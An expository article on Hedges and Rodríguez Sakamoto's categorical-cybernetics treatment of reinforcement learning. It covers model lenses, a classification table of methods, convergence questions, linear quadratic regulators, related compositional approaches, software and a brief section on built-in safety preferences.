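In a network, the change is a gradient with respect to all the weights, and the update rule is an optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent or Adam. Unlike a table update, adjusting the weights for one state also changes the estimates for others. Rodríguez Sakamoto's post has the backward map pass the loss itself to the update rule. The map has to send the target or the gradient instead, because a loss of 0.25 could mean that the estimate is too high or too low.

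In actor-critic methods, an actor with weights θ chooses actions through a policy π_θ, and a critic with weights ω estimates values through V_ω. Only the actor appears in the forward part of the model lens, because the critic never acts on the environment. Both the paper and the thesis define the change to θ as (r − V_ω(s)) times the gradient of log π_θ(s, a), which points in the direction that makes action a more likely.

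Taken literally, with r as a single reward, this would train the actor to pursue only immediate reward, because V_ω(s) is the same for every action and subtracting it doesn't change the actor's average update. The usual one-step version instead uses δ = r + γV_ω(s′) − V_ω(s), which includes an estimate of future reward. The critic's update also uses δ, multiplied by the gradient of V_ω(s).

The thesis classifies learning methods by the inputs and outputs of their model lenses. The table below follows that classification. It lists SARSA and Q-learning separately, adds a row for deep Q-networks, and shows actor-critic in its usual form.

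| Method | Parameters | Feedback | Backward map returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | V | none | a revised value for every state |
| Monte Carlo | Q-table | s, a and the rewards that follow | target r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … for (s, a) |
| SARSA | Q-table | (s, a, r, s′, a′) | target r + γQ(s′, a′) for (s, a) |
| Q-learning | Q-table | (s, a, r, s′) | target r + γ max Q(s′, ·) for (s, a) |
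| Deep Q-network | weights θ | (s, a, r, s′) | gradient of (Q_θ(s, a) − G)², with G fixed |
| Actor-critic | weights θ and ω | (s, a, r, s′) | δ times the gradient of log π_θ(s, a), and δ times the gradient of V_ω(s) |

The dynamic programming row needs no feedback because f and U are part of its backward map. In the Monte Carlo row, the backward map does not use the current Q, so the model lens stores nothing between its two passes. The thesis also includes schemes that treat the policy and V as separate parameters with a backward map for each, so value improvement and policy improvement can run on different schedules.

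Removing parts of a method turns some of the rows into others. Without its bootstrapped term, Q-learning's target is just r, the Monte Carlo total for a one-step episode. If Q-learning averages over all next states using a known f instead of sampling them, it becomes value iteration on Q-functions.

### Bandits, recorded data and prediction

The thesis classifies environments in a similar way, by what they carry from one step to the next. In an ordinary environment, the action can influence later states. A contextual bandit carries nothing forward from its response to the next state, so the action has no such influence. For example, a website might choose an article for each visitor and observe whether the visitor clicks, but the choice doesn't affect who arrives next. A multi-armed bandit, such as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, has no state, so the environment is just a rule,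 possibly random, that turns an action into feedback.

In offline learning, the agent learns from recorded experience. Each round, the environment draws a record from a dataset and gives the agent the recorded state. Whatever the agent chooses, the environment then returns the recorded action and its outcome. Q-learning can use records made under a different policy because its target doesn't depend on which action came next, but it has no direct evidence about actions missing from the data. SARSA, run on the same records, estimates the value of the policy that produced them.

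Prediction problems arise when the set of actions has only one element. The agent then has no decisions to make and only learns how much reward to expect. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto suggest that "observer" would be a better name for such an agent.

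## What the construction shows about learning agents, and what it leaves out

In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto present dynamic programming, Monte Carlo methods, temporal difference learning and deep reinforcement learning as extreme cases of one setup, built around the model lens. They call this "strong evidence that this approach is a natural one". The strength of that evidence depends on how easily an algorithm could have failed to fit the setup.

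Almost any procedure that acts, receives feedback and adjusts stored numbers can be written as a lens over ordinary sets. A lens is any pair of functions with the right inputs and outputs, and no equation has to link them. Lenses for data structures usually obey extra laws, for instance that writing back an unchanged address leaves the record as it was, but the lenses here don't have to. If X, X′, Y and Y′ have two elements each, there are 4 possible forward functions and 16 possible backward functions, and all 64 pairs are lenses. SARSA's model lens remains a lens if someone changes the target from r + γQ(s′, a′) to r − γQ(s′, a′), which makes the learner treat good prospects as bad, or to the constant 17, which makes it ignore its rewards. We therefore learn little about the well-known algorithms from the fact that they are lenses too.

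The construction is more informative in its types, which determine what each part can use. The Monte Carlo backward map doesn't receive the current Q-table, so it can't bootstrap. Composing n copies of B(π) also gives a single optic that discounts by γⁿ, which a list of functions wouldn't show.

The best evidence comes from what the framework excludes, such as policy improvement, because a claim that something is excluded could have turned out false. But these exclusions come from the inner lens, the one to which K applies. Q-learning's target bypasses that lens and enters the model lens as an ordinary function, as any other target could. The unification claim therefore rests mostly on the model lens, which is the more permissive of the two.

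Explicit interfaces are arguably useful even when they exclude little. Rodríguez Sakamoto complains that reinforcement learning uses "agent", "environment" and "model" inconsistently, and the types settle some of this. They classify a method by whether its backward map receives samples, current estimates or both. Dynamic programming receives only estimates, Monte Carlo only samples, and temporal difference learning both. The distinction is much older than optics, but a compiler could enforce it in a program with these types.

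The types also separate the agent from its environment. The functions f and U are inside the environment, and only states and rewards cross to the agent. The agent only applies a policy and records what happened. Learning takes place in the model lens and the update rule, so a "learning agent" in the everyday sense is the agent, the model lens and the update rule together.

The two papers and the thesis contain no new learning algorithm, no performance measurements and no safety guarantee. Rodríguez Sakamoto describes deriving new algorithms from first principles as part of a "seemingly distant goal".

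### Convergence and continuous time

The right type doesn't guarantee that a learner converges. Replacing γ with 2 in B(π) still gives an optic, but for a state that leads back to itself with a reward of 1, repeated updates from an initial value of 0 give 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

Both papers therefore rely on standard theory for convergence. The usual proof combines the contraction property, which gives a single fixed point, with an order on value functions. Value improvement preserves this order, so raising V at any state never lowers an updated value. This helps show that the fixed point is optimal.

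In their 2022 paper, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto ask whether these facts could follow from the category itself. The category would have to be enriched in ordered metric spaces, meaning that the optics between any two objects would have a distance and an order, and composition would respect both. They suggest two ways to define this distance. One compares only the backward passes, while the other also compares the forward passes, using a distance between probability distributions.

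If optics are compared only by their backward passes, composition can increase the distance between them. Suppose γ is ½ and two actions both earn nothing, but one leads to a state worth 8 and the other to a state worth 4. Both optics have the backward pass r ↦ r/2, so the distance between them is zero. Attaching V gives 4 for one and 2 for the other, so the distance becomes 2. Comparing the forward passes as well avoids this, provided that V doesn't change too steeply between nearby states.

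The 2024 paper suggests using complete metric spaces for the backward pass, but leaves the details to future work. In the final chapter of the thesis, Rodríguez Sakamoto repeats the 2022 question and reports that it is still open. A positive answer would cover dynamic programming but not, by itself, learning from samples. Standard convergence proofs for Q-learning also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace, and the types don't ensure either condition.

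Continuous time is a different kind of problem, because composition joins one time step to the next and continuous time has no smallest step. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto propose assigning an optic to every interval of time and requiring the optics for adjacent intervals to compose to the optic for the whole. Discounting already works like this. If γ is 0.9 per second, the optic for half a second multiplies by √0.9, or about 0.949, and two of them in a row multiply by 0.9. They hope the continuous-time version of Bellman's equation, a differential equation, will then emerge as a fixed point. The thesis still lists this as future work. For now, one has to cut the pendulum's motion into steps before the optics apply, and open games can't yet handle pursuit games, in which one player chases another in continuous time.

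### Hidden states and unavailable actions

The constructions mostly assume that the agent can see the state. If the owner of the machine can't tell whether it is worn, a sensible policy would depend on how long it has run since its last repair. A policy that depends only on the present observation can't use that information.

The 2022 paper sets such cases aside, although Myers's lenses allow for them by including a function from states to observations. In the later construction, the environment has a memory that can hold hidden information, and the contextual bandit already reveals only part of its state. The construction lacks a general account of an agent that forms beliefs about the hidden part. The thesis briefly describes the problem in terms of an unknown embedding of the observations into the states. An embedding would match each observation to its own state, whereas the usual difficulty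 is that several states produce the same observation.

The 2022 paper ignores cases where the available actions depend on the state. The 2024 paper leaves them out for simplicity, noting that the generalisation they require, dependent optics, is "only partially understood". The thesis handles them with a set of permitted state–action pairs and a function that returns the state in each pair. On the 4×4 grid, each corner allows two moves, each of the other edge squares three and each inner square four. This gives 48 pairs, compared with 64 if every move were available everywhere. But Rodríguez Sakamoto then returns to fixed action sets, both for the linear problems below and for reinforcement learning. The thesis lists hidden Markov models, which concern unobserved states, as future work, but does not list state-dependent actions.

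### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

The thesis goes furthest beyond the papers in its treatment of linear quadratic regulators. In these control problems, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, the cost is quadratic, and the aim is to minimise the total cost. Under these restrictions, a formula gives the best action.

In the simplest case, the state x and the control u are single numbers, the next state is x + u, and each step costs x² + u². A controller wants to bring x to zero without using too much force. Suppose the cost from the next state onwards is p times that state squared. The total is then

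x² + u² + p(x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −px/(1 + p). Substituting this back gives a cost of

(1 + p/(1 + p))x².

The new cost is again a multiple of x², so the coefficient p describes the whole function, and each iteration replaces p with 1 + p/(1 + p). Starting from p = 0, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615, approaching about 1.618. The best control approaches −0.618x, which removes about 62 per cent of the remaining deviation at each time step.

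The rule for updating p is a case of the Riccati equation, which in general acts on matrices. Rodríguez Sakamoto divides it into two operations. The first expresses the total cost as a function of x and u, and roughly corresponds to value improvement. The second eliminates u by minimising over it, and roughly corresponds to policy improvement.

Theorem 4.4.3 of the thesis states that this procedure respects composition. One can solve each step separately, working backwards, or join the steps first and choose all the controls at once. For two steps with no final cost, the joined problem is to minimise

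x² + u² + (x + u)² + v²,

where v is the second control. The best choices are v = 0 and u = −x/2, which give 1.5x², in agreement with the sequence above. The theorem also allows the dynamics, and even the number of state variables, to change from step to step. That matters for a pendulum far from its balance point, where the linear approximation changes as the pendulum moves.

So the choice of action is part of what composes here, which was not possible with B(π). The theorem doesn't contradict the result that policy improvement is not an optic, because it uses a different kind of arrow, a decorated span. A span from the present state to the next consists of a set of state–control pairs, with one function that returns the present state and another that returns the next. The decoration is the cost of each pair. The span doesn't fix the control, whereas an optic's forward pass must produce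 the next state, so it needs a control law beforehand. Rodríguez Sakamoto points out in section 4.4.5 that finding this law is the goal. Once found, the law gives an ordinary value improvement optic.

The method depends on the cost remaining quadratic. If the controller can't use a force greater than 1, then with p = 1 the formula still holds for x = 2, where the best control is −1. For x = 4 the formula gives a control of −2, but the best available control is −1, which gives a cost of 26 instead of the predicted 24. The controller must also know the dynamics, so this is a result about planning, and the thesis doesn't extend it to learning from samples.

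It does cover one form of partial observation. The Kalman filter estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, and Rudolf Kalman showed that the Riccati equation solves this problem too. Suppose a hidden number drifts with variance 1 at each step, and each measurement has an error of variance 1. If the starting value is known exactly, the variance of the prediction before each measurement is 1, 1.5, 1.6 and so on, the same numbers as before. Rodríguez Sakamoto expresses this correspondence as a functor, a map between categories that respects composition. The thesis's filter formula instead gives the variance after each measurement (0.5, 0.6, 0.615 and so on), so the two sequences match only when compared half a step apart.

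### What other accounts compose

Optics compose time steps, and each step involves the whole set of states. Other researchers have used related mathematics to compose different things.

Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu compose tasks in *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025). Each object in their category is an entire decision process, and an arrow maps the states and actions of one process to those of another while preserving the transition probabilities. An operation called a pushout glues two processes along a shared part, so that finishing one task can lead into the next.

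In a 2022 version of the work, Bakirtzis and colleagues also show how to remove dangerous states, along with every action that has any chance of leading to one. Two robots on a 4×4 grid have 256 joint positions, and removing the 16 in which they share a square leaves 240. No remaining action can put both robots on the same square, provided the transition probabilities are right, though the robots could still swap places. A state in which every action carries a risk has no actions left. The category Bakirtzis and colleagues use allows state-dependent actions from the start and leaves the choice of learning algorithm open. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto regard the two approaches as compatible.

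*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) composes regions of a large model, each with entrances and exits, to maximize the probability of reaching a target state. In its example, one policy for the first region reaches the region's two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and another reaches them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. Which policy is better depends on the chance of reaching the target from each exit. If those chances are 0.8 and 0.3, the first policy succeeds with probability 0.37 and the second with probability 0.54. If they are 0.2 and 0.7, the first succeeds with probability 0.53 and the second with probability 0.26.

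Their algorithm works out these later chances first and uses them to solve each region. When the same region appears again with similar chances beyond it, the algorithm can reuse the earlier result and bound the error, or solve the region again if the bound is too loose. This helps with models that have more than 100 million states, which don't fit in memory. Composing copies of B(π) doesn't make the set of states smaller.

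Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto cite two other approaches that are relevant to gaps in the optic account. Feys and colleagues treat a decision process as a coalgebra, a function that maps each state to its reward and possible next states. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto suggest combining this approach with their own to deal with convergence. Botta and colleagues express dynamic programming in dependent type theory, where the type of available actions can vary with the state.

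### Software and several learners

Some of the software is older than the papers. In 2019, Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss used open games to run value iteration on a model of the dilemma between cutting emissions and risking climate collapse. They checked this proof of concept against Barfuss's Matlab program. Philipp Zahn later wrote a much more advanced implementation of reinforcement learning with open games. Its code was still closed in 2025, although at least one research paper has used it.

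Karachalias and van der Silk (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Open Games*, connected a Haskell library for open games to RLlib, a Python library for reinforcement learning, so that agents could train on games written in Haskell. The CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes a more recent project. The engine was designed to check whether a given set of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own. The institute adapted it to let several agents learn at once, for research on sellers who adjust their prices in response to competitors.

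Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto expect their methods to suit such problems because the pieces compose. But learning is harder with several agents, because each agent's environment changes whenever another agent learns. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each player always plays the best reply to the other's last move, their moves cycle forever. The contraction argument for a single agent doesn't carry over to several agents, and connecting their lenses doesn't restore it.

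### Safety and built-in preferences

Hedges's claims about learning agents concern their structure. In the abstract for the Bayes Centre talk *Introduction to categorical cybernetics* (2023), Hedges lists values in reinforcement learning among "things that compose optically", along with derivatives and payoffs in games. Neither the abstract nor the two papers suggest that this structure makes an agent safe.

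The CyberCat Institute, which Hedges co-founded, works more broadly on the theory and software needed to govern systems that can learn and make decisions. Its posts on AI safety include one about keeping a state machine within a set of safe states and a proposal to simulate markets in which AI makes economic decisions.

The post closest to reinforcement learning is CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024). It starts from neural networks whose design reflects known features of their data. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filter to every part of an image, whatever weights it learns. The post proposes building preferences into a system's design so that, whatever it learns, it works towards some states of the world and away from others. People would still have to agree on which states are good or bad, and the proposal is meant to connect their decision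 to the network's design.

In the model lens, a designer could get a weaker guarantee of this kind by choosing a forward part that never produces a policy of running a worn machine. The restriction would hold for every setting of the parameters, before and after training. But it would restrict only actions. To avoid a state of the world, a reinforcement learner also has to find out where its actions lead. If it also has to learn to recognise a worn machine, it may run one that it has mistaken for a good one.
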